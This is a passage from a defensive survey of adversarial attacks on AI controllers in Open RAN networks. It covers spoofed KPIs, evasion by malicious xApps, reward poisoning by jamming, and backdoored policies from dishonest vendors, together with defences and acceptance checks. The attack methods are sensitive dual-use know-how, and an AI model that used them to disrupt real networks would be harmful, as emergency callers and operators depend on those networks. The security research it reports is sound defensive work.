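Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, study false reports sent to the near-real-time RIC by a compromised base station or by an intruder who spoofs traffic on the E2 interface. Despite the title, this is an evasion attack, because it does not alter training. The researchers rate the likely harm for six standard uses of the RIC. They rate traffic steering and energy saving as high, since false reports could trigger wrong handovers or switch off a group of cells. The ratings are their own judgement and assume ordinary mobile service; they add that the harm for any of the six could be severe if a vital application were involved. The study measured how well a detector works, but it did not measure loss of service because no controller acted on the false reports.

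Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) ran the whole control loop in *Rogue Cell*. They consider a network in which several operators own cells and earn money for each phone they serve. The open-source O-RAN software steers traffic with several xApps. One flags phones with poor service, another forecasts the service each phone would get from neighbouring cells, and a third chooses the cell. The forecaster is a statistical time-series model, and no part of the chain they attacked uses reinforcement learning. A dishonest operator trains an imitation of the forecaster, uses it to find false KPIs that produce a favourable forecast for its own cell, and has the cell report them.

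The researchers connected the real RIC software to a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones. The dishonest cell's average rose from 4.3 phones to 10.6, or about 2.5 times as many. The paper gives this as an increase of 248.5%, but that figure is the new average as a percentage of the old one. One neighbour fell from 14.3 phones to 8.2, and to 7.2 in a test with two dishonest cells. The results do not include the bitrate or delay the phones experienced. The steering software was nevertheless moving phones, which could include a paramedic's, to a cell because of a false forecast.

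### An xApp that alters shared data

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a malicious application on the RIC. The attacker can read the telemetry and the victim application's decisions, and can write to the shared store that holds the victim's inputs, but has no prior information about the victim's model. It trains an imitation model on the observed inputs and decisions, then uses it to find input changes that alter the victim's decisions.

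One victim was an xApp that detects interference so that the base station can adapt its transmissions. Its control loop must finish within a second, which gives it some protection, because computing a fresh alteration for each input took 1.4 to 4 seconds on the two larger imitation models timed. The researchers therefore calculated one alteration in advance and added it to every input. The other victim was an rApp that saves power by switching extra-capacity cells on and off according to how busy they and their neighbours are. Both victims are classifiers trained on labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. The table shows how each performed against a precomputed alteration from the same type of imitation model.

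| Strength of the alteration | xApp's accuracy | rApp makes any wrong decision | rApp makes the attacker's chosen decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.2 | 92.7% | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 84.7% | 49.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 90.0% | 68.8% |

On an over-the-air radio testbed, the attacked xApp failed to detect the interference, the base station kept a fixed transmission setting, and throughput fell while block errors rose. Gajjar and colleagues tested the rApp on a commercial emulator, where the attack switched off two of six capacity cells during a busy hour. Phones on those two cells moved to the cell that covers the whole area, and throughput dropped abruptly. The paper plots these effects but gives no percentage for the loss.

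### Phones that mislead a learned scheduler

*FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these four studies that attacks reinforcement learning. A base station with several antennas can serve several phones at once on the same frequencies if their radio channels differ enough. Computing the best group of phones exactly is slow, so a learned scheduler picks a group every millisecond using each phone's channel measurements and its average data rate so far.

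The hostile phones falsify only their own channel measurements. They have a copy of the policy but don't know the other phones' exact measurements. The policy includes the mean and spread of the measurements from training, which the hostile phones use to estimate a plausible range for the other phones' measurements. They search for one set of false values that makes the policy less likely to serve a victim across that range, and reuse it throughout the attack.

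In simulation, with four hostile phones among eight, a victim's data rate fell from 88.5 to 26.6 megabytes per second, a loss of 70%. With eight hostile phones among 16, the loss was 46%. A single hostile phone reduced the victims' rate by 9.5% more than random false measurements did. The attack worked even though the scheduler's reward favours users who have received little data, which should help a victim recover.

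An ordinary subscriber would not have the policy, but a supplier, an insider or someone with a captured base station might, and could then recruit phones in one cell. Each run covered only half a second of network time. The scheduler had not been trained against false inputs, so the 70% figure applies to an unprepared system.

### What a signature proves

The easiest defence is one that O-RAN's security specification already requires. According to Gajjar and colleagues, xApps must present certificates signed by the operator and communicate with the near-real-time RIC over encrypted connections. If base stations also sign each report, together with a timestamp and sequence number, an intruder on the E2 link cannot forge reports or replay old ones, which removes the spoofing route in the KPI poisoning study.

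As with training updates, a valid signature does not prove that the contents are true. If a thief has altered the station's counter to show three phones instead of 30, the station signs "three" and the RIC accepts it. Signing would not have changed the outcome in *Rogue Cell*, because the dishonest operator owns its cell and holds the proper key. The scheduler attack also passes the check, because an uncompromised base station would sign the false measurements it received from the phones. Encryption would not have stopped that attack either, since the hostile phones do not need to intercept messages.

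Signatures are still worth having, partly because they tie a false report to one station, so the engineer knows which cabinet to visit. Dishonest sources deserve more attention than they have received. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) maps the experimental research and finds that most of it concerns RICs and xApps, and that the central and distributed units of base stations are badly under-studied.

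### Limiting who can write

Gajjar and colleagues' malicious application needed to write to data that other applications read, which an interference detector has no reason to do. The operator can let only the telemetry collector write raw measurements and give each xApp a separate place for its own results. The operator can also restrict which applications can read another's decisions, because the attacker needed those decisions to train the imitation.

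O-RAN supports such permissions by role and by attribute, but someone has to set them correctly and keep checking them. Gajjar and colleagues cite an audit of community-developed RIC software that found hard-coded credentials and insecure defaults. They also point out that operators check an application when they install it, but most RICs do not monitor its behaviour afterwards, so dormant code in a signed package can run later. Proposals in the research map include short-lived tokens for xApps and access control that traces what an application does as it runs.

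Some applications need to write shared data to do their job. Gajjar and colleagues describe a malicious rApp that prepares and combines KPIs for other applications and alters them in the process. Removing its write access would also stop its legitimate work, so the operator should keep the raw measurements where that rApp cannot reach them and compare a sample with its output.

### Comparing a report with the rest of the network

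To catch incorrect measurements from a source that holds a valid key, the operator needs evidence that the source does not control. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer et al., 2026) describes a check based on such evidence for a cloud provider's long-distance network, where a conventional program, not a learned one, chooses the routes. In five years of reports on major outages, incorrect inputs to this program were the most common cause, behind more than a third of cases. In one outage, a software update sent out a map of the network before all the routers had responded, so the map was missing about a third of the capacity. The program computed the best routes for that map, which congested the real network. The existing checks tested only whether the map, or any region in it, was empty.

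CrossCheck relies on the fact that the bytes leaving one end of a link should match the bytes arriving at the other, and a router's incoming traffic should match its outgoing traffic. In the provider's network, the two ends of a link agreed within 4% for 95% of links. CrossCheck compares the traffic demand given to the route-choosing program with the load the routers counted. Where counters disagree, it takes a weighted vote among up to five estimates of the load. A false demand figure causes contradictions along every path the traffic takes, while a broken counter causes only a few local ones.

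CrossCheck ran on live data for four weeks, without the power to block anything, and raised no false alarms. It also caught a bug that had doubled every demand figure and that engineers took most of three days to notice. In simulations, it found every error that changed total demand by 5% or more and raised no false alarms even when 30% of the counters read zero.

Those errors imitate software bugs, but an attacker who controlled several routers could alter their counters to match each other. The proof that CrossCheck repairs false counters covers only one link at a time. A run takes about ten seconds, which is fast enough for an rApp but too slow for an xApp.

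The same idea applies to a base station. If the small station reports three phones and 2 megabits per second while the core network is sending it 40 megabits per second, one of the two figures is wrong, and a thief in the roadside cabinet can alter only the station's. A real drop from thirty phones to three would also leave handover or disconnection records elsewhere in the network. To detect a dishonest cell, the operator can compare the service forecast for its customers' phones with the service they received after moving to that cell. Measurements that arrive later are still useful because they show which sources to stop trusting.

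Fixed limits based on past traffic are easier to write but riskier in an emergency. Krentsel and colleagues warn that they can reject unusual but genuine inputs, such as when a disaster affects many routers at once. Even when a wildfire causes a surge in calls, the bytes leaving the core should roughly match those arriving at the station. When measurements conflict and it is unclear which is right, keeping the station awake wastes some electricity, but acting on the lower one may cut off a caller.

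### Detecting unusual reports

Anomaly detectors learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag departures from it. Alimohammadi and colleagues trained one on three hours of reports from 50 emulated phones, with some of the reports replaced by values drawn from a distribution with a higher average. It caught between 62% and 99% of the false data, doing better with longer sequences and larger changes. Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which they consider fast enough for the near-real-time RIC, but that is too slow for the RIC's fastest control loops, which run in 10 milliseconds. The false values also tended to be too high, while a sleep controller is most dangerous when its readings are too low.

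Their follow-up, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025), turns the detector into an xApp and lets the operator decide which applications must use verified reports. Very fast applications can bypass the check. Operators should grant this exception sparingly, because these applications also leave people the least time to notice a mistake.

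Aizikovich and colleagues' detector compares each cell's reports with its past reports and with a summary of the other cells. It caught every malicious report in the test, with an overall accuracy of 99.2%. About 1% of legitimate reports also raised an alarm, as calculated from the published scores. At that rate, a network of 600 cells that checked one report per cell each minute would produce about six false alarms a minute. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row removed the false alarms in the test but caused the detector to miss some malicious activity.

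Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies*, met the same trade-off on radio hardware. Their xApp detects jamming from the share of data blocks that phones fail to receive. A longer window makes false alarms rarer but short bursts harder to catch, and with a window of 10,000 reports the chance of detection exceeded 50%. They suggest setting the alarm threshold during a period that a separate instrument, such as a spectrum analyser, confirms to be free of jamming. Once the xApp made the base station use its most robust transmission setting, 95% of packets completed a round trip within 56 milliseconds under pulsed jamming, compared with 199 before. (Jamming can also corrupt the rewards of a controller that is still learning, which the next section covers.)

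Weak jamming in their tests was hard to detect but did little harm. An operator can't assume that weak evasion attacks are also harmless. In Gajjar and colleagues' experiments, the attacker built a copy of the victim's model with the same architecture and used it to compute a separate alteration for each input. This cut the interference detector's accuracy to 55%, even at the smallest alteration strength in their table.

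### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with correct labels to the training data, so the model learns to give the same answer despite the alteration. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first, which smooths the boundary between answers and gives an attacker less gradient information to use. Neither method slows the model once it is deployed.

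Gajjar and colleagues tried both distillation and adversarial training on the interference detector, and counted the attack as successful once accuracy fell to 50%. Distillation barely helped, increasing the average alteration needed for a successful attack by only 0.05. The researchers suggest that the attacker's imitation model copies the smoothed boundary too. For adversarial training, they added 10,500 altered examples to 1,500 ordinary ones. This increased the alteration needed by 0.16, to about 0.35, but the attack still succeeded. The test favoured the defence because the defender generated the altered examples with the same type of imitation model that the attacker used. On the power-saving rApp, adversarial training again did better overall, though distillation was more effective against the weakest alterations.

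Kirana and colleagues warn that adversarial training can fit a model to known alterations and leave it weaker against new ones, and that the extra computing may be too much for radio network equipment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also report heavy computing demands and note that more sophisticated attacks may still succeed.

Training on altered inputs is harder in reinforcement learning because they change the controller's actions during training, and therefore the data it learns from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that mixing altered inputs into training often made it unstable or left the policy vulnerable to strong attacks. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, an earlier attempt to do this raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5. Their method instead penalises the policy during training whenever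 its choice differs between the true state and a false view in B(s), which reduces D in the formula above. It made policies markedly more robust in ten games and simulated control tasks, none of which involved network management.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) goes further and trains an attacker alongside the policy, improving each in turn against the other. Either method still needs a realistic B(s). If the designers assume errors of 5% but a thief can set the counter to any number, the policy trains against the wrong attack. The policy can also become too insensitive to its measurements. A controller that ignores the difference between three phones and 30 is no use for saving power.

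### Combining several filters

An ensemble combines several models or filters in the hope that they do not all fail on the same input. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle et al., 2025) puts three filters in front of a deep Q-learning policy without retraining it. The first adds a little random noise, the second reconstructs the input from patterns learned on clean data, and the third keeps only the main directions in which clean data vary. The policy acts on the average of the three results.

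In a simulated motorway, an attack cut the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each of three filters alone raised the reward only to about 7, while the average of all three raised it to 18.4 and cut the collision rate to 0.09. In a simpler merging task, the averaged filters recovered nearly all of the lost reward. However, the attack was a simple one-step method that ignored the filters, and an attacker who knew about them could account for them when computing the attack.

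Filters of this kind remove patterns that look wrong. A report of three phones at two in the morning looks normal, so all three filters would pass it. Combining controllers that read different sources would make more sense for a base station, such as one that reads the station's counters and one that reads the core network's records. The station would sleep only if both agreed. This costs more than filtering because the operator must train and maintain a second controller, and it fails if one intruder can reach both sources.

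## Protecting rewards and checking policies for hidden triggers

Once a controller has finished training, false measurements mislead it only while they keep arriving. If the controller is still learning, as in the Malaga trial, false rewards also change its policy, so the harm continues after the attacker has left. An operator can avoid this by freezing the policy before installation, but the supplier may already have trained it to behave wrongly.

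### How a short attack leaves a long error

Consider a station with one state and one action that earns a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-learning update simplifies to:

Q ← Q + 0.1 · (r + 0.9 · Q − Q) = 0.99 · Q + 0.1 · r

With untampered rewards, the value settles at 10, because 0.99 × 10 + 0.1 = 10. If an attacker forces the reward to 0 for 50 updates, each update multiplies the value by 0.99, so it falls to about 6.05. Once the untampered rewards return, each update closes 1% of the remaining gap. The value takes about 206 updates to get back within 5% of 10 (a gap of 0.5), which is about four times as long as the attack.

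For an xApp that updates every 100 milliseconds, that means a five-second attack and 21 seconds of recovery. An rApp that updates every 15 minutes would need more than two days to recover from a half-day attack.

Recovery can take longer when the controller has a choice of actions. If false rewards push the estimated value of staying awake below that of sleeping, the station stays awake only when it picks that action at random. With two actions and one random decision in ten, this happens in about one decision in 20. The estimate is therefore corrected only about once every 20 decisions until it again exceeds the estimate for sleeping.

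Someone who controls the station's counters, or the software that computes the reward, can change the reward directly. Cross-checks against the core network's records may expose this. An outsider with a radio transmitter can instead lower the reward by making the network perform badly. Cross-checks don't help here because the transmissions really did fail and the reward is accurate. The controller is then trained as if its own decision had caused the failure.

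### Jamming a controller that allocates spectrum

*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of jamming against a controller that divides spectrum between slices. In the paper's simulation, a base station uses Q-learning to decide which requests from 30 phones get its 11 resource blocks (small shares of the radio spectrum). A successful request earns a reward equal to its priority, and a failed one earns nothing.

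The jammer can interfere with only a few blocks at a time and cannot read the controller's table or the priorities, so it runs its own Q-learning. It observes which blocks are free, picks some to jam, and counts the requests that fail. It can count them because a phone reports a failed transmission with a short message, called a negative acknowledgement, which the jammer can detect without decoding.

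The attack lasted 10,000 slots of 0.23 milliseconds each, or 2.3 seconds. Shi and colleagues compared this learning jammer with one that picks blocks at random and a myopic one that always maximises the immediate damage. The table shows how many slots the controller took to recover from each attack.

| Blocks jammed at once | Learning jammer | Myopic jammer | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,038 | 1,035 | 1,197 |
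| 2 | 1,191 | 1,060 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 1,548 | 1,028 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 2,086 | 1,207 | 1,180 |
| 5 | 2,038 | 1,365 | 1,202 |

These figures overstate the lasting damage. The researchers counted the controller as recovered once its average reward over the previous 1,000 slots was back to normal. Slots from the attack stay in that average for up to 1,000 slots, so even a controller that relearned instantly would take nearly that long to count as recovered. When one block was jammed, there was little sign of lasting harm. When four were jammed, the learning jammer delayed recovery by roughly another 1,000 slots, or a quarter of a second.

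With five blocks jammed, the average reward during the recovery period was as much as 2.71 below its normal level of 3.03. The myopic jammer did less harm because its choices were predictable, and the controller learned to work around them during the attack. Continued learning can therefore also be a defence.

### Pausing, randomising and misleading the jammer

Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of defence. The simplest, Q-Protect, stops updating the Q table when the running average of the reward drops by 10%. In the one-action example, suppose that average covers 100 updates. Ten rewards forced to zero lower it by 10%, and by then the value has fallen only to 9.04. If learning pauses there until the attack ends, recovery takes about 65 updates with untampered rewards instead of 206.

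Another defence makes the controller harder to predict. The controller chooses at random among equally good actions, or among all actions worth at least half as much as the best one, which can reduce performance even without an attack. The third defence misleads the jammer by having phones send their failure messages on blocks that it isn't monitoring. If the jammer has jammed all of a phone's blocks, the phone sends several messages so that the jammer overestimates its success.

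All of these shortened recovery when the jammer hit at least three of the 11 blocks. When it hit one block, the improvement was insignificant, and when it hit two, randomising made recovery slower than having no defence. Combining the three worked best in most cases. On a smaller system with five blocks, the combination cut the total loss of reward from 418 to 321 when the jammer hit two blocks, but increased it from 253 to 267 when the jammer hit one.

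Salehi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* that pausing learning does not stop the interference itself. In their simulation, an experienced base station passes what it has learned to a newer one, so anything false it learned spreads too. An adaptive jammer cut throughput by about half and raised delay by 60%. Suspending learning and repeating the previous action worked against constant jamming but not against the adaptive jammer, which kept hitting the blocks in use.

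Salehi and colleagues got better results with decoys. An extra antenna transmits on unused blocks so that the jammer attacks those instead. They report 80% more throughput and 70% less delay than under attack. If the 70% is taken literally, the delay would be less than half of what it was before the attack, so the percentages are hard to interpret. Decoys also use power and need unused blocks, which an emergency network may not have during a surge of calls.

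A wildfire can lower the reward by 10% without any attacker, and pausing then stops the controller from adapting. Shi and colleagues' scheme does not distinguish this drop from one caused by an attack. Pausing is still safer for most high-risk networks because it keeps a policy that engineers have tested, but someone should then check that the policy suits the situation. The operator should also measure the drop from a fixed baseline, because an attacker could lower a baseline that followed recent rewards in small steps without ever setting off the pause.

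### Why a jammer spares the largest slice

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) examines attacks on whole slices rather than individual requests and measures violations of service guarantees. The simulated base station has 11 resource blocks and serves three slices. Broadband needs five blocks, ultra-reliable low-latency traffic needs three, and sensors need one. The attacker is a jammer that can hit at most five blocks and learns from a reward for each slice transmission that fails.

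Jamming broadband would use the whole budget and cause one failure. Jamming the other two slices takes four blocks and can cause two failures, so the jammer learned to rarely jam broadband. The margin is small because broadband has a request in 60% of slots, low-latency traffic in 40% and sensors in 30%. A jammer that did not know which slices were active could expect 0.6 failures per slot from jamming broadband and 0.7 from jamming the other two together. Different traffic or an attacker who cares about one particular slice could reverse the choice.

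Strict guarantees also make a slice easy to attack. The low-latency slice must succeed in 95% of its requests over the last 20 slots. It makes only about eight requests in that window, so one failure lowers its success rate to 87.5% and breaks the guarantee until the failure drops out of the window. Broadband makes about 12 requests and needs only 85%, so it can absorb one failure. In a high-risk network, the low-latency slice is most likely to carry an ambulance's video or a substation's trip signal.

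After the jamming stopped, violations fell quickly to zero in the broadband slice but took longer to do so in the low-latency and sensor slices. Tashman and Cherkaoui attribute the delay partly to stricter targets. That fits the low-latency slice but not the sensor slice, whose 80% target is the lowest of the three. Their other explanation, that the jammer had concentrated on those two slices, fits both. The controller's average reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked, so the damage was not permanent in this simulation, but such a recovery would be too slow for a protective relay.

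The reward formula magnifies the jammer's effect because the controller loses two points per slot for every slice whose guarantee is broken but earns only 1.3 points for serving all three. Removing the penalty would raise the reward but hide the broken guarantees, so the operator should keep the penalty and protect the small, strict slices first.

### Choosing which rewards to falsify

An attacker with direct access to the reward can also time the attack. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes an attacker that waits until a wireless controller is performing well, then shrinks the reward or reverses its sign. In the one-action example, reversing the reward for 50 updates would lower the value to about 2.1, and recovery would take about 275 updates with unaltered rewards.

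In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) attacked a controller that estimates the value of its actions using several networks, called critics. Their attacker falsified rewards when the critics disagreed, which did consistently more damage than tampering at regular intervals or when the controller was exploring. Spot checks at random times could easily miss such an attack.

Some tasks are harder to poison than others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants the controller to adopt a particular policy, such as putting a station to sleep every night. To keep changes few, the attacker can falsify only the rewards for staying awake. Once the station sleeps as intended, there is almost nothing left to change. False rewards therefore become rarer as the attack succeeds, so an auditor should look hardest at the early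 part of training.

The attack fails when the attacker cannot make staying awake look worse without also changing the rewards for sleeping, which can happen when a controller estimates both from the same features. The attacker then has to keep tampering with rewards as long as training continues. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that solving an optimisation problem shows whether a controller resists the attack. Their proof requires rewards and changes of state to be linear in the features, which a real network rarely satisfies, so a favourable result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee resistance. It is also weak evidence of safety against an attacker who only wants disruption and doesn't care which bad policy results.

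Few high-risk networks need a controller that learns from every reward as it arrives. The operator can instead record experience, compare it with the core network's records, leave out periods of suspected jamming, and train a new version offline. If live learning is essential, the operator should save copies of the policy at intervals. Restoring a copy from before the attack avoids the 206 recovery updates, if someone can tell when the attack began.

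### Policies that arrive with a backdoor

Careful training helps only if operators train their own policies. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, point out that many operators can't afford to train a good controller, so the market for ready-made xApps is growing. A dishonest vendor can sell an xApp with a backdoor that makes its policy take a harmful action when a trigger appears in its telemetry. The vendor builds this weakness into the policy, whereas an evasion attacker has to find one in a sound policy.

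Attackers usually plant a backdoor in reinforcement learning by changing the reward during training. They give the harmful action extra reward when the trigger is present and penalize it when the trigger is absent, so the policy behaves well in ordinary tests. Backdoors can also spread through shared training, as the worked case later shows.

The trigger can look ordinary. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding randomly placed squares of lava. When five of the squares formed a cross, training rewarded the agent for stepping into it. Such a cross can occur naturally but seldom does. In another test, the trigger was a group of bystanders moving in formation around a wheeled robot.

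An attacker can activate such a trigger by arranging the surroundings, without breaking into a sensor. In a mobile network, a few phones might activate one by joining and leaving a cell in a set order, and ordinary subscribers could carry them.

### Removing unusual parts of the input

ORAN-DEFEND is a filter for a bought-in xApp that the operator can neither inspect nor retrain. It relies on the fact that network measurements tend to move together. Each input in the tests contains eight KPIs over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers, but most of the normal variation lies along a few directions. The filter learns 20 of these directions from clean telemetry and removes everything else:

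ŝ = μ + U · Uᵀ · (s − μ)

Here s is the input, μ is the average clean input, and the columns of U are the 20 directions. The xApp receives ŝ instead of s. The filter also raises an alarm when the part it removes is larger than the part it removes from 99% of the clean inputs. For an xApp that makes ten decisions a second, that threshold would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds.

Suppose there are only two KPIs, signal strength and bitrate, both measured relative to their averages, and they normally rise and fall together. The filter then replaces each value with the mean of the two values. If the true reading is (1, 1) and a trigger adds (0.6, −0.6), the input becomes (1.6, 0.4) and the filter restores it to (1, 1). If the trigger subtracts 2 from both, the input becomes (−1, −1), which looks like ordinary weak coverage, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

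The filter can also hide an emergency. When hundreds of people call from close to the station, signal strength is high but each phone's bitrate is low, say (1, −1). The filter turns that into (0, 0), so the xApp receives data that indicate average conditions instead of congestion. The real filter keeps more directions, but it has the same problem if its clean data contain no examples of crowds or failed masts. The operator therefore needs to include verified records of such events in the clean data.

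Uddin and colleagues tested the filter on recorded O-RAN telemetry, with an xApp that chose between maintaining and degrading service. They planted backdoors with four published methods. In the main test, the filter recovered 100% of the lost return (total discounted reward) under all four. However, most of that loss was a fixed penalty for each harmful decision. With the penalty set to zero, the return under attack was only −0.16, compared with −4.91 at the highest penalty. The experiment therefore shows that the filter prevented harmful decisions, but not how much users' service would have suffered without it.

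The perfect recovery also depends on a condition that the researchers imposed but a real attacker has no reason to meet. They removed the part of each trigger that lay along the 20 normal directions, leaving only the part that the filter deletes. The condition comes from earlier work by Bharti and colleagues, whose mathematical guarantee for this kind of filter requires it.

Uddin and colleagues usefully also tested without the condition. In that test, the trigger directly lowered the bitrate and raised the error rate in the same KPIs that the policy uses. The table shows how much of the lost return two filters recovered. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal telemetry and can capture curved patterns as well as straight directions.

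| Backdoor method | What it corrupts in training | Size of the part outside the normal directions, relative to the whole trigger | Recovered by ORAN-DEFEND's projection | Recovered by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards as they arrive | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | Stored experience, by adding invented examples | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | Stored rewards | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
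| BadRL | Only the most sensitive steps | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The projection failed almost completely against two methods, and its alarm did little better than guessing. The autoencoder looks much more promising, although the tests did not include a trigger designed to survive its reconstruction. A classifier distinguished triggered from clean inputs perfectly, but it was trained on labelled examples of both, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't supply.

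The projection also needs clean calibration data. When a tenth of the data came from poisoned telemetry, the projection's recovery under BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter had learned the trigger as part of normal variation.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, had already found the same weakness in Bharti and colleagues' filter. In the video game Breakout, the filter removed a conspicuous white square but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick. Vyas and colleagues instead monitored the activity inside the policy network. In a grid-crossing task, classifiers trained only on clean episodes detected up to 92% of episodes with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of clean ones. To use this method, an operator needs access to the policy's weights, which a vendor may refuse, and a safe response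 to alarms, such as handing over to a fallback controller.

### Searching for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches a policy for a hidden trigger before an attacker uses it. The method requires a simulator and the ability to run the policy, but not the policy's weights or clean data. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique that board-game programs also use to find strong moves. The planner tries sequences of inputs, as an attacker would, and records how much each one degrades the policy's performance. It then spends more of its trials on variations of the most harmful sequences, while still trying some random ones.

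One of their tests used a mobile-network simulator in which the policy assigns phones to cells and sets transmission power. The attacker controls one phone, and a particular sequence of its signal measurements makes the policy disconnect another phone that has a stable signal. The researchers built some backdoors that responded to their triggers almost always, some that responded fairly often and some that responded rarely. Each search for a trigger could use up to 1,000 simulated episodes.

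| How often the backdoor responds | Plan2Cleanse finds a trigger | PolicyCleanse, an earlier method | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Fairly often | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search found no triggers in policies without a backdoor, but it missed 26.5% of the time when the backdoor rarely responded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no search of this kind can cover every possibility, and they recommend repeating it from different random starting points. Three independent searches with that miss rate would all miss only about 2% of the time. The misses probably aren't independent, though, because a trigger that is hard to find once is likely to be hard to find again.

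Plan2Cleanse can also run alongside the live controller. When a phone's behaviour comes close to a trigger the search has found, the planner simulates alternative actions and replaces the policy's choice with the best one. In the simulator, this kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean policy. Each replacement took about 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many xApps but too slow for the fastest control loops, which run in 10 milliseconds. This defence does not protect against triggers the search missed.

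ORAN-DEFEND's projection can remove a trigger that nobody has found, as long as it looks unlike normal telemetry. Plan2Cleanse searches for triggers in a simulator, so it can find one that looks normal if the simulator can reproduce it and the resulting damage lowers the reward. The search could miss a backdoor that favours one customer without reducing the total reward, unless the tester also scores fairness. An operator with a good simulator should start with the search, because it produces a specific sequence that engineers can replay and show to the vendor.

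### Acceptance checks for a supplied policy

An operator can combine several checks before putting a supplied policy on a live network. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | What the operator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the signature and the record of who trained the policy, on what data | Cooperation from the supplier | A dishonest supplier, or an intruder in an honest supplier's training system |
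| Compare the network's structure with the published design | The model file | A backdoor in the weights |
| Measure performance on recorded telemetry and in a simulator | Representative data, including emergencies | Any trigger that the data do not contain |
| Analyse the weights for statistical anomalies | The weights, and ideally similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Backdoors in large models, or of an unfamiliar kind |
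| Search for harmful input sequences | A simulator and many trial runs | Rare triggers, and conditions the simulator cannot reproduce |
| Run the policy with an input filter or activity monitor | Clean telemetry; the monitor also needs the weights | Triggers that resemble normal data, and some that the monitor has not learned to separate |

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models. They also found that working backwards from a model to its trigger takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew. Many network policies are small; the xApp in the ORAN-DEFEND tests, for example, had only two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Weight analysis is therefore worth trying, and the purchase contract should give the operator access to the weights. However, methods that worked on images often failed on other data, so the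 tester needs to validate them on telemetry policies with deliberately planted backdoors.

A backdoor that works only occasionally can still help an attacker who has many chances to present the trigger, as Reese and colleagues point out. A phone can repeat a sequence all day, so testers should replay a suspicious sequence many times and from different network states before dismissing its effect as chance.

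Testers may also find a harmful input that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe such "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. The operator can reject the policy without establishing the vendor's intent, because an attacker could exploit a natural trojan as well as a planted one.

Repairing a backdoored policy is riskier than replacing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since a model can keep hidden weaknesses after repair. Where possible, the operator should retrain from scratch on data and rewards it controls, or buy from another supplier and repeat the checks. Updates need the same checks because a new version can contain a backdoor that the old one lacked, and the operator should install only the exact file that passed.

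## A worked case: base stations that learn together when to sleep

Sleep control combines several of the risks described so far, because each base station learns from rewards and then shares what it has learned. Researchers at the University of Ottawa and Ericsson simulated attacks on such a controller in two studies. *Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used eight small cells, and *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 20. Unlike most of the poisoning experiments above, both studies measured the attacks' effects on the network as well as on the model.

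### The simulated network and its reward

In both simulations, a large macro station covers the whole area and never sleeps. Each small cell in that area chooses among three modes. An active cell runs at full power, a sleeping cell switches off part of its equipment but wakes quickly, and a cell in deep sleep saves more power but takes longer to wake. When a cell sleeps, its phones move to the macro station, so a wrong decision congests the macro station but does not remove coverage.

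| | Eight-cell study | Twenty-cell study |
|---|---|---|
| Phones per small cell | 10 | 3 to 11 |
| Traffic per small cell | 30 to 70 Mbps on average | 12 to 18 Mbps at peak |
| Power used in sleep | 50% | 50% |
| Power used in deep sleep | 35% | 15% |
| Reward weights for throughput, packet loss and power | 0.1, 1 and 0.01 | 0.25, 1 and 0.05 |

The state tells a cell which mode it is in, how much traffic it and the macro station carried in the last five time steps, and its current throughput. The eight-cell study adds the current delay. The reward is

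r = w₁ · b − w₂ · ε − w₃ · P

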